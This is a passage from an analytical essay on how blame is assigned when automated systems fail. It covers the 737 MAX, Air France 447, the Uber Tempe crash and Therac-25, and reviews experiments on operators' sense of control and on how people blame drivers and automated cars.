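But it is hard to blame the crew for those mistakes. The captain was 29 and had over 5,500 hours on 737s, though he had reportedly not trained on the airline's 737 MAX simulator. The first officer had 207 hours on the type. They had about six minutes, a shaking control column, contradictory instruments and a hand wheel that was very hard to move. Some situations are recoverable even though many competent crews would fail to recover from them, so the NTSB could criticise this crew without withdrawing its criticism of Boeing's assumptions. Both countries had an interest in the findings, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline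 and the United States had designed and certified the aircraft.

### The redesign and the court cases

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The new MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. Pilots now learn about MCAS and train for it in a simulator. It is difficult to argue that the original design was the best anyone could have done, because these changes required no new science and the aircraft already had the second sensor.

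The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed the same day to defer prosecution. The appeal court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) describes what followed. In May 2024 the department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department promised not to prosecute if Boeing paid 1.1 billion dollars and took remedial measures.

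The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025), but held that he could not block it merely because he disagreed with the government. Some of the victims' families appealed, though Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 families supported the deal (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). The Fifth Circuit ruled against the appeal in March 2026 and declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

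Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, was the only individual to stand trial. He had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

In the civil cases, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and the families who agreed to this gave up claims for punitive damages. Most cases have settled, leaving juries to set damages in a few. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third such trial in Illinois. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury there awarded 29 million dollars to the family of a United Nations engineer in August 2026. That month, Naoise Connolly Ryan, the named party in the failed appeal, whose husband died in the crash, heard Boeing admit 100 per cent responsibility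 for it in open court, according to Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash as a main example. On the Airbus A330, computers interpret the pilots' stick movements and, in normal operation, reject any command that would stall the aircraft. On this flight, ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without the stall protection.

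One of the junior pilots pulled the stick back, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. The crew had several minutes to recover by lowering the nose, but the design made this harder. The two sticks moved independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing while the other pulled. When the angle of attack became extreme, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted, and it stopped again if he pulled the nose back up.

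The French investigators found that the blocked probes started the sequence of events and that the crew's responses led to the crash. They also cited poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and inadequate training. Airbus knew that the probes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The NTSB later noted a resemblance to the 737 MAX accidents, in which the many messages also did not help the pilots work out what had failed.

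The pilots died, so no court could try them. A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in 2023. It found both companies negligent but ruled that nobody could be certain their negligence had caused the crash. An appeal court tried them again in late 2025.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

The software's shifting classification of the pedestrian was one problem in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an expectation that the Volvo system would have stopped the car in time.

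A camera inside the car recorded the safety driver looking down until just before the impact. In its final report, from November 2019, the NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Uber's poor supervision of its drivers, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

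Within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A prosecutor cleared the company of criminal liability a year later, as MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reports. The state charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

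### Therac-25

The Therac-25 overdoses of the 1980s show that the operator is not always blamed. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. In one fault, if an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the screen showed the correction but part of the machine kept its earlier settings. The patient then received the strong beam with no target in the way.

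The screen showed only "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested too small a dose. One operator pressed the key to continue, and the patient received a second massive dose. An earlier model had hardware that cut off the beam in such a case, but the manufacturer left it out of this model and relied on software. When hospitals first reported injuries, the company replied that its machine could not have caused an overdose. A hospital physicist and the operator eventually reproduced the fault by practising the keystrokes until they were fast enough.

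Regulators declared the machine defective, and the manufacturer settled the victims' lawsuits. The operators took little of the blame, although they had typed the commands. They had made an ordinary mistake and corrected it, and they could tell what the beam was doing only from the patients' cries of pain.

### Testing the moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

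During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the reactor. No instrument showed them the water level directly, and the indicator they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Newspapers still blamed "human error", by which they meant errors by the control room's operators, not its designers.

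The idea is that the operator takes the blame despite having too little control to deserve it. These are separate claims, and in the cases above, often only one is true.

In the Uber case, the driver took all of the criminal punishment. Her blame was at least partly deserved, because she had brakes to prevent the death and watching the road was her main task. But it seems unfair that nobody at Uber was charged, since the company had suppressed the automatic braking, removed the second person and left one driver to watch a car that rarely needed her. Experiments on operators have found that people do this kind of task badly. Calling her a crumple zone is reasonable if it means that she took other people's share of the blame as well as her own, not that she was blameless.

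News reports on Air France 447 also concentrated on the pilots and mentioned the probes and the training further down. The criticism of the pilots was more incomplete than false. Elish accepts that they had enough information to react, even if the system had prepared them badly for it.

The 737 MAX pilots come closest to having too little control. The first crew had not heard of MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew knew of the remedy but had never practised it against this failure. In both cases the software kept undoing the pilots' corrections. They bore very little responsibility under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. Some commentators blamed them and suggested that American pilots would have coped. Dan Carey, who led the union of American Airlines pilots, told Congress that the facts did not support this. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who had landed an airliner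 on the Hudson River, testified that aircraft should not contain "inadvertent traps" for their pilots.

Boeing received most of the blame in this case, but some descriptions of the crashes can still seem to fault the pilots. The Fifth Circuit wrote in 2026 that the crashes "were caused by pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. The pilots were unfamiliar with MCAS because Boeing had removed it from their manual.

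Elish suggests that the Therac-25 operators escaped blame because the accidents came to public attention slowly, after inquiries had already identified the manufacturer's fault, and because the operators could not have known that anything was wrong. The second reason fits the 737 MAX fairly well, but the first does not, because both crashes were worldwide news within hours. Boeing's position became hard to defend after a second aircraft crashed in the same way and Congress published the company's internal emails. Blame may also depend on whether the operator is alive to be punished. The airline pilots were dead, whereas the Uber driver had survived and a video showed her looking away.

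Even when a manufacturer was blamed, the blame fell on the company. Boeing paid, and nobody at Boeing went to prison. None of the proceedings made a particular person answer for the decision to use one sensor, as a victim's family might want.

Elish does not claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and a few famous cases cannot show how common the pattern is. She studied mainly how the American press and public assigned blame. Showing that they assigned it wrongly would require a separate argument about who deserved blame.

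### What investigators do not see

Under international aviation rules, investigators look for causes to prevent further accidents and are not supposed to apportion blame. When the NTSB names a driver's inattention as the probable cause, it is not finding her culpable, though newspapers and prosecutors can easily read it that way. A cause can be blameless, like the bird that may have struck the Ethiopian sensor. A serious wrong may also never appear as a probable cause because nobody can prove it made a difference, as the French court found with Air France and Airbus.

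Flight recorders show which switches the crew moved and when. They show much less about what the crew understood, and the knowledge condition for responsibility depends on their understanding. Investigators also know how the flight ended, which makes the right response look more obvious than it was at the time.

Investigations mostly start with a failure, so they are a poor guide to how often control algorithms prevent one. When an Airbus computer blocks a command that would have stalled the aircraft, the flight lands safely and usually nobody writes a report. Elish notes that highly automated systems have made flying significantly safer. Someone who read only accident reports would conclude that pilots should have much more authority over the software, and might well cause more crashes by acting on that conclusion.

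Because investigators mostly study accidents, their findings also don't show how often operators succeed. Of the three 737 MAX flights described above, one crew recovered and two did not, but flights selected this way can't be used to estimate how often pilots catch this fault. If 100 crews met a fault and 95 dealt with it, investigators would study the five crashes and find that the crew failed in every one. They would find the same if no crew ever succeeded. The captain of the first Lion Air flight did not report that the stabiliser had run away, and investigators learned how his crew had saved the aircraft because it crashed the next day.

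## Experiments on operators

An experimenter can present the same fault to many people and count how many catch it, which an accident investigator cannot do. Experiments can also distinguish between an operator's ability to control the machine, feeling of control, and actual influence on the outcome. A control algorithm can change each of these without changing the others.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

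The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably. They then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, along with the jobs of watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either job.

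Bainbridge cited research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, which had found that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Like Wiener, Bainbridge also saw that an operator cannot check decisions that a computer makes faster than a person can, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

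Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without practice and because the operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects doesn't have that time. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator takes over only once the fault is too serious for the automation to handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

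A designer can therefore give someone a duty and, by the same design, make that person less able to carry it out, which matters for blame. The safety driver in the Uber crash was looking at her phone, which is worse than a lapse of attention. But Bainbridge had warned about jobs like hers 35 years earlier, and this counts against the company that removed the second person from the car.

Later research on driving mostly supports Bainbridge. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* summarises studies in which drivers who relied too much on automation became less vigilant and reacted more slowly. It also cites evaluations of commercial driving systems, which found that drivers often did not know how well the system could react, or how well they could react themselves.

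### Steering together or taking over

If passive watching is the problem, keeping the driver's hands at work might help. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports a test of this idea by researchers at Delft University of Technology. In a simulator, 24 drivers wearing virtual reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car held its speed at 50 km/h, so they could only steer.

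Each driver made one drive without help, four with shared control and four with traded control. Under shared control, the driver could feel the software's pull on the wheel and push against it. Under traded control, the software steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel to take full control. Once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second, the software gradually took over again.

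On every automated drive, the software failed once without warning. It steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the rider, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver stepped in.

Drivers reacted sooner under shared control than under traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. Part of it may come from how the researchers measured reactions. They counted a driver as having reacted once the driver's force opposed the software's under shared control, but only once the driver gained authority under traded control. A driver with a hand resting on the wheel might resist a turn before noticing anything wrong. But drivers also stayed further from a collision under shared control, by 0.35 standard deviations, and the researchers measured that the same way for both. So shared steering probably helped, though by less than the reaction times suggest.

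After each drive, the drivers rated their experience from 1 to 10. The more they and the software pushed against each other, the less they felt that the car understood their intentions. But the software followed a path recorded in advance, so it never took any driver's intentions into account. A driver's impression that a car responds to their reasons is therefore poor evidence that it meets the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

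Neither how often drivers took over nor how far they moved the car from the software's path predicted how responsible they felt, although the researchers had expected feelings of responsibility to increase with both. Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high under both kinds of control. Some said afterwards that supervising or correcting the car was their job. One felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force a movement, and another when their hands were off the wheel.

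The researchers had told the drivers that they remained fully responsible, so the ratings may partly reflect that instruction. This is worrying because, if telling drivers that they are responsible is enough to make them feel it, a manufacturer can create that feeling without giving them the means to prevent a crash.

Drivers also reported more control on drives where they had reacted later, contrary to the researchers' prediction. If larger studies confirm this result, drivers may feel most in control when they have nearly lost control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make drivers more aware of their own part in it.

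The study, with 24 drivers, is too small to settle much. The drivers were aged 23 to 36, came from one university's student and research community, and faced no real danger. The two control systems were deliberately simple, and the traded version gave no warnings. Of 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour, the researchers confirmed only one, between steering conflict and feeling understood. They could easily have missed others in such a small sample, so the study does not establish that taking over has no effect on how responsible drivers feel.

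It also cannot test Bainbridge's main worry, because the researchers warned the drivers that the software might fail, and it then failed on every automated drive. A real driver may go for months without a failure.

### Measuring the feeling of control

"Sense of agency" is psychologists' term for the experience of causing an event through one's own action. People hardly notice it until something goes wrong, such as when they press a switch and the light doesn't come on.

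Experiments commonly measure people's sense of control in two ways. One is to ask them how much control they had. The other is to have them estimate the time between an action and its effect. Suppose you press a key and hear a tone 400 milliseconds later. You will tend to judge the gap as shorter than it was if you pressed the key voluntarily, and as longer if something made your finger move. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this effect in 2002 and named it intentional binding.

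Binding can be measured without mentioning control, so people cannot simply give the answer they think the researcher wants. But it is an indirect measure, and several studies have found that it does not match people's ratings.

Automation usually weakens the sense of agency. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian and colleagues found that people carrying out flight tasks had less sense of agency as the automation increased. In another 2012 experiment, David Coyle and colleagues varied how much a computer helped people with a task. Participants' sense of agency stayed intact with a little help but fell with a lot, even when the help got them what they wanted.

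A weaker feeling of control may be accurate, because the person does less when the software does more. The feeling is misleading when it doesn't match the facts, as it was for the students who followed a robot arm's movements without realising that they were not controlling it.

Many operators tell a computer what to do instead of moving anything themselves. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on this. In the better one, 50 people played a simple game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In one condition, players pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

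The players estimated either the gap between their key press and the voice or the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement. After adjusting for the true length of the gaps, Didion and colleagues found that players judged the first gap about 42 milliseconds too short on average, but found no such shortening of the second. By this measure, people felt agency over the computer's response to their command but not over the movement that the response produced. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference.

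When asked directly whether they had caused the movement, most players who had chosen the direction with the arrow keys said yes, and most who had pressed the space bar said no. So people can judge that they caused an outcome without having felt it at the time. Their judgments were also sensible, since the players who used the arrow keys had determined which way the ghost went.

The timing result is weaker than it looks because the second gap began with the computer's voice, not the player's key press. The experiment shows that people did not bind the computer's act to its result, but it did not measure whether they bound their own act to that result. Binding also tends to fade as gaps get longer, so a test of the whole sequence would need to control carefully for gap length.

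More importantly for responsibility, the experiment doesn't show how people feel when they cause harm. Players who could choose a direction went for the points more than 99 per cent of the time, and the researchers excluded the few trials in which they chose to lose. Losing a point in a ghost game is also not much like injuring a pedestrian.

Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that make people stop and think about their responsibility before giving an instruction. This is reasonable for an officer planning a mission or a nurse setting up an infusion pump, who have time to think, but it would be dangerous for a driver who needs to brake.

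Lacking an immediate feeling of agency is not much of an excuse for someone who gives a harmful order through a computer, because they knew what they had asked for and could have thought about the consequences. A strong feeling of agency does not make someone guilty either. Bernard Williams's lorry driver, for example, did nothing wrong, though he may feel terrible about the child he ran over.

### Does less felt control make people reckless?

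An operator who feels little control might stop caring what happens, or might become more careful. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, tested this with a game in which students inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump earned them a small sum, but the balloon burst at a random point and a burst balloon paid nothing, so pumping for longer meant taking more risk.

In the first experiment, 55 students made about 17 pumps per surviving balloon when they pumped by hand and about 15 when a computer did the pumping. But the computer pumped every 0.3 seconds until the student pressed a key to stop it. Anyone who hesitated might lose the money, so the students may have stopped it early just to allow for their reaction time.

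The second experiment avoided this problem because the computer did the pumping throughout and only the start of each round varied. At the highest level of automation, the balloon began to inflate by itself. With no automation, students chose when to start and which key to press. The average rating of agency rose from 3.8 to 5.1 out of 7 as students got more choice.

Their risk-taking changed much less. They averaged 20.5 pumps at the highest level of automation and 21.7 at the lowest level that still included some. They felt the most agency with no automation, but their risk-taking did not differ significantly from that in the automated versions.

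Chen and Zhang's statistical analysis does not justify their strong conclusion that the sense of agency fully accounts for the effect of automation on risk-taking. The students rated their agency after each round, when they already knew how it had ended. Someone who had let a balloon grow very large and kept the money might well have felt more in control because of that success.

In a third experiment, the computer sometimes gave a warning when the balloon was about half full. The students knew whether the chance of a warning was 80, 50 or 20 per cent. They made about 37 pumps and rated their agency at 3.9 when the chance was 80 per cent, compared with about 32 pumps and a rating of 3.5 when it was 20 per cent.

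Chen and Zhang describe the higher number as greater risk-taking. But the students knew from a warning at half capacity that they could safely continue for a while, so pumping for longer was often a good use of that information and not necessarily more reckless.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Chen and Zhang cite studies in which automated driving led to riskier behaviour, and one from 2023 in which *less* reliable automation increased the sense of agency. They suggest that the 2023 study found the opposite of what they did because its automation gave false alarms, whereas theirs missed dangers. That may be right, but nobody can yet infer from an operator's weak sense of agency that the operator was careless.

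### How much of the decision was the operator's?

Feelings aside, operators have some actual influence on what a system does. Douer and Meyer's formula measures it as the fraction of the uncertainty about the action, Z, that remains once you know the automation's advice, Y:

human share = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy, H, of 1 bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0.

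The earlier figure of 0.47 was for an operator who goes against evenly split advice one time in ten. If the operator is a gunner whom the system advises to fire half the time, the gunner also fires half the time overall, so H(Z) = 1. For someone who knows the advice, the uncertainty is

H(Z given Y) = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

Dividing this by 1 gives a share of about 0.47. The share falls to 0.08 if the gunner disobeys only one time in a hundred, and to 0 if the gunner always obeys.

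The share also depends on how often the system gives each kind of advice. If it advises firing only one time in ten and the gunner is as obedient as before, the gunner fires in 18 per cent of cases, H(Z) falls to 0.68, and the share rises to 0.69. The share rises because the advice varies less and so accounts for less of the variation in what happens, even though the gunner is no more independent.

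Douer and Meyer calculate the share of responsibility that a perfectly rational operator of an automated weapon would have. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, as measured by a standard index of sensitivity. The share is around half when both are good at this, and higher when both are bad, because poor advice gives the operator little reason to change a decision.

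They also find no difference between a weapon that fires only if the operator approves and one that fires unless the operator stops it. An operator who considers every case will make the same decisions with either weapon, given the same information. But operators get tired and distracted, and if the operator looks away, the first weapon does nothing while the second one fires. Bainbridge's argument about vigilance is a good reason to care about this difference, even though the formula does not account for it.

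A more serious objection is that the formula gives operators a higher share for disobeying at random. Suppose both kinds of advice are wrong one time in ten. An expert who overrules the advice whenever it is wrong, and only then, gets a share of 0.47 and is right every time. A gunner who disobeys one time in ten at random gets the same share but is right only 82 per cent of the time, whereas a gunner who always obeyed would be right 90 per cent of the time. A gunner who always does the opposite of the advice still gets a share of 0, because anyone who knows the advice can predict the action.

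The share is useful for detecting a human role that is only nominal. If an organisation says that a person makes the final decision but the share is close to 0, the person is probably approving whatever the system suggests. A high share is much less informative, since it could come from skill, stubbornness or chance.

### What people think their share is

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared real people with the ideal. They had 60 students act as factory inspectors and judge whether rectangles on a screen were good items or defective ones, with the defective ones tending to be longer. A red or green square showed a system's classification of each item. The task was easy for half of the students and hard for the other half. Every student worked with both a good system, which was right 87 per cent of the time, and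 a poor one, which was right 69 per cent of the time.

| Students' task | System | Share for an ideal user | Average measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The students came fairly close to the ideal, except when the task was hard and the system was good. They should then have relied on the system almost completely, but they kept nearly half of the decision for themselves and performed worse than the system would have alone. Their larger share therefore reflected poor judgment, and it would have harmed patients if the rectangles had been X-rays.

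In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave 30 more students the hard task and changed the good system's threshold so that it almost never missed a defect but also flagged 65 per cent of the good items. The students' share was 85 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when the threshold was suitable, though the system was just as good at telling good items from defective ones.

A manufacturer that fears blame for a missed danger can set the alarm to go off at almost anything. Operators then have to decide which alarms to believe, and when one of them dismisses a real one, the manufacturer can point out that the alarm was sounding.

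The students also rated how much they had relied on the system and how much it had contributed. The average ratings of the six groups had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares, so people seem to have a fair idea of when they are contributing more and when less. The students did not estimate percentages, though, so the result does not show that people can accurately judge the size of their share.

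It is also unclear how the students knew how much they had contributed. Their opinion of the system explained more of their ratings than their measured contribution did. They may have reasoned that the system was good, so they could not have added much. This reasoning works if people can tell how good a system is, and these students could, because the screen showed them after every item whether they had been right. A driver gets hardly any such feedback. If a bad system looks impressive, its user might underestimate their own part in its mistakes.

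Douer and Meyer also asked students whether a person helped by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with the hard task and the good system answered 4.3 out of 7 on average, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The two questions differ too much for a strict comparison, and Douer and Meyer rescale the answers before comparing them, which removes any difference in their general level. Still, the raw answers fit the ordinary view that a person can contribute little to a decision and remain responsible for it.

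### From influence to blame

These shares are averages over many decisions, but blame usually concerns just one. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two further scores for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. The other measures how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew.

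Their numerical example could describe an operator and an alarm. Danger is present in 20 per cent of cases. The alarm goes off, and on that evidence alone the chance of danger is 72 per cent. But the operator has also taken a reading, which on its own would put the chance at 1 per cent. Taken together, the two pieces of evidence make it 8 per cent. A correct decision is worth 10 points, a needless reaction costs 10 and a missed danger costs 20. The expected values are

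reacting: 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4

ignoring the alarm: −0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

In one case, the operator ignored the alarm and the danger turned out to be real. The operator supplied 79 per cent of the information behind the decision by Douer and Meyer's first score, and the decision was completely reasonable by their second. The operator therefore had most of the influence on the decision but did nothing wrong. An investigator who knew only that the alarm had sounded might easily conclude that the operator was at fault.

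The reasonableness score has a technical flaw. It depends on the difference between expected values, so it changes with the units used to count gains and losses. In the example, reacting to the alarm would score almost 0, but it would score 0.20 in units ten times as large and 0.85 in units a hundred times as large. The best option always scores 1, but the score for any other option means little until somebody chooses a standard unit.

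The measure also takes the operator's information as given. If an operator neglects to take a required reading and has only the alarm to go on, reacting to the alarm is the best decision on that evidence, so the operator scores a perfect 1. But if the reaction was needless and hurts someone, the operator is to blame for not taking the reading. Similarly, an inspector who approves every recommendation without reading it has a 0 share of the decisions, but is to blame for contributing nothing if there was enough time and information to do better.

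*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a different measure, for moving people and machines. It builds on the idea that one party is causally responsible for another's situation to the extent that it reduces the actions available to the other. This suits traffic better than a formula for yes-or-no decisions. For example, a car that cuts in front of a cyclist leaves the cyclist with fewer possible actions, regardless of what anyone advised. The paper treats causal responsibility as a possible precondition for blame, so blame may also depend on other conditions, such as knowledge and fault.

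*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) goes further and calculates a degree of blameworthiness. It compares the action someone took with an alternative and adjusts for what each party knew. This comes closer to moral judgment, but only because someone must first decide which alternative each party should have taken and what each should have known. If we compare the Ethiopian Airlines crew with a crew that left the stabiliser motor off, their decision to switch it back on looks harmful. Boeing's decision to use one sensor looks far more harmful when we compare its software with a version that used both, and Boeing had years to make that decision.

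## Experiments on how people assign blame

Most people who assign blame after a car crash were not in the car. To study how they judge, psychologists write a short story about an accident, change one detail at a time, and ask readers to rate how much everyone involved is to blame. Because the writer decides what happened, readers cannot disagree about the facts, as they might after a real crash.

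### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known experiments of this kind. In most of their stories, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers, while a standby driver watches and should step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In Tesla's Autopilot, the machine is the main driver and the human is on standby. In Toyota's Guardian system, the human is the main driver and the machine is on standby.

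In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver swerves into a pedestrian, so only the standby driver errs. In a "missed intervention", the main driver is heading for a pedestrian and the standby driver fails to swerve into the next lane, where nobody would have died, so both err. Readers rated how blameworthy each driver was, and how much each had caused the death, on scales from 0 to 100.

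When only one driver erred, readers rated that driver about 64 points higher than the other in the first study and 58 points higher in the second. It made no reliable difference whether the driver who erred was a human or a machine. So readers can be expected to blame a controller that overrides a correct human command, and they would probably not blame the wheelchair user whose chair turned left when the user pushed right.

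When the human and the machine both erred, readers blamed the human more, by about 17 points in each of the first two studies. Awad and colleagues also conclude that people blame a machine less when a human shares control. Readers gave a machine that was the main driver a blame score of 68 when its standby was another machine but 57 when its standby was a human, although the main driver had done the same thing in both cases.

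But the drop from 68 to 57 may not reflect a bias. Readers may have assumed that one company built both machine drivers, and so blamed it for two failures. With a human on standby, the company is responsible for only one. The drop in the second study, from 76 for a fully automated car to 60 for a car with a machine as the main driver and a human on standby, may not reflect a bias either, because the maker of a fully automated car has taken on the whole job of driving.

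### Why the gap shrank

The extra blame on the human varied a lot across the five studies:

| Study | People | Stories in which both drivers erred | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Plain description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | The car kills five people instead of one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Written like a news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Same as study 4, national sample | 2.6 |

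In the third study, the car could avoid five pedestrians only by swerving into a sixth. Staying on course is not clearly an error here, and a German government commission on automated driving has said that cars must not sacrifice uninvolved people to save others. Readers blamed everyone less, which limited how much the blame for the human and the machine could differ.

The fourth study returned to clear mistakes, but the stories now looked like news articles, readers rated only blame and not causation, and each reader saw one story instead of two. Any of these changes might have narrowed the gap.

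The fifth study kept the fourth's set-up and changed only the sample. The earlier readers came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first two studies, their median age was in the early thirties and more than half had a degree. The fifth sample matched the American population. Its median age was 49, and 30 per cent had a degree. The fourth and fifth studies' estimates differ by about 8 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Age, education or practice at answering surveys might explain it, but the study cannot show which.

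The fifth study is the best guide to what Americans in general think. Its estimates of blame were about 66 for a machine as the main driver and 70 for a human on standby, so people blamed both heavily. The human got more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups. But the gap was under 3 points, which is weak support for Awad and colleagues' prediction that juries will tend to absolve manufacturers when both parties err. They suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to correct this tendency.

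### When the automation alone is at fault

Liu and Du seem to have found the opposite. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes their experiments, which also used invented crashes of partly automated cars. When the automation caused the crash, people assigned more blame to it and its manufacturer than they assigned when a human driver caused the crash. They also thought the victim should receive more compensation and judged the crash more severe and less acceptable, whether it injured or killed someone. Liu and Du call this "blame attribution asymmetry" and suggest that automation's mistakes arouse stronger negative feelings.

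The two findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Liu and Du compared separate crashes, each with a single culprit, while the 17-point gap is between two culprits in the same crash. In a hypothetical case that fits both findings, a reader gives a machine 80 and a human 70 for crashes that each caused alone, then gives the machine 60 and the human 70 when both fail.

This resolves most of the conflict. But only one driver erred in the bad interventions too, and there Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference in blame between human and machine. However, their estimate averages over drivers who erred and drivers who did not. If participants blamed machines more than humans among drivers who erred, but humans more than machines among those who did not, the two effects would cancel out.

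Later work is also divided. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, who read about a human and a machine acting independently on the road, in a hospital or in war. They blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether it was the human or the machine.

The results of studies with only one driver mostly match Liu and Du's. In an experiment from *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about mistakes by a lone driver and blamed machine drivers more than human ones, in both simple and complex situations. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that people blamed an automated vehicle more than a human driver for the same illegal manoeuvre. For legal manoeuvres, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. Professional training does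 not seem to remove the effect. The law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski presents data from 967 trial judges, who assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances.

People may blame a machine more when it fails alone than when it fails alongside a human. A manufacturer that keeps a human on standby may therefore receive less blame, even if the human rarely prevents a crash.

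### Drivers who could not have coped

In the stories so far, the standby driver fails to act, and readers aren't told whether a real person could have done better. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) examined this with 250 licensed drivers. In their story, a partially automated car drives well for a long time, then suddenly signals its driver, Robyn, to take over. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. Robyn was paying attention in some versions, and in others had been distracted for seconds or minutes by the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind.

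Readers rated a distracted Robyn about 31 points less aware of the situation on a 100-point scale than an attentive one, and those who thought Robyn was less aware also thought Robyn was less able to take over. Yet they held a distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible. They assigned far less responsibility to the car and its manufacturer than to Robyn, and did not assign them more when Robyn was less able to act.

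Readers held drivers whose minds had wandered about as responsible as drivers who had chosen to play with the entertainment system. Blaming someone for that choice is reasonable, but nobody decides to let their mind wander, and Bainbridge's argument about vigilance suggests that hours of watching a car drive itself make mind-wandering likely.

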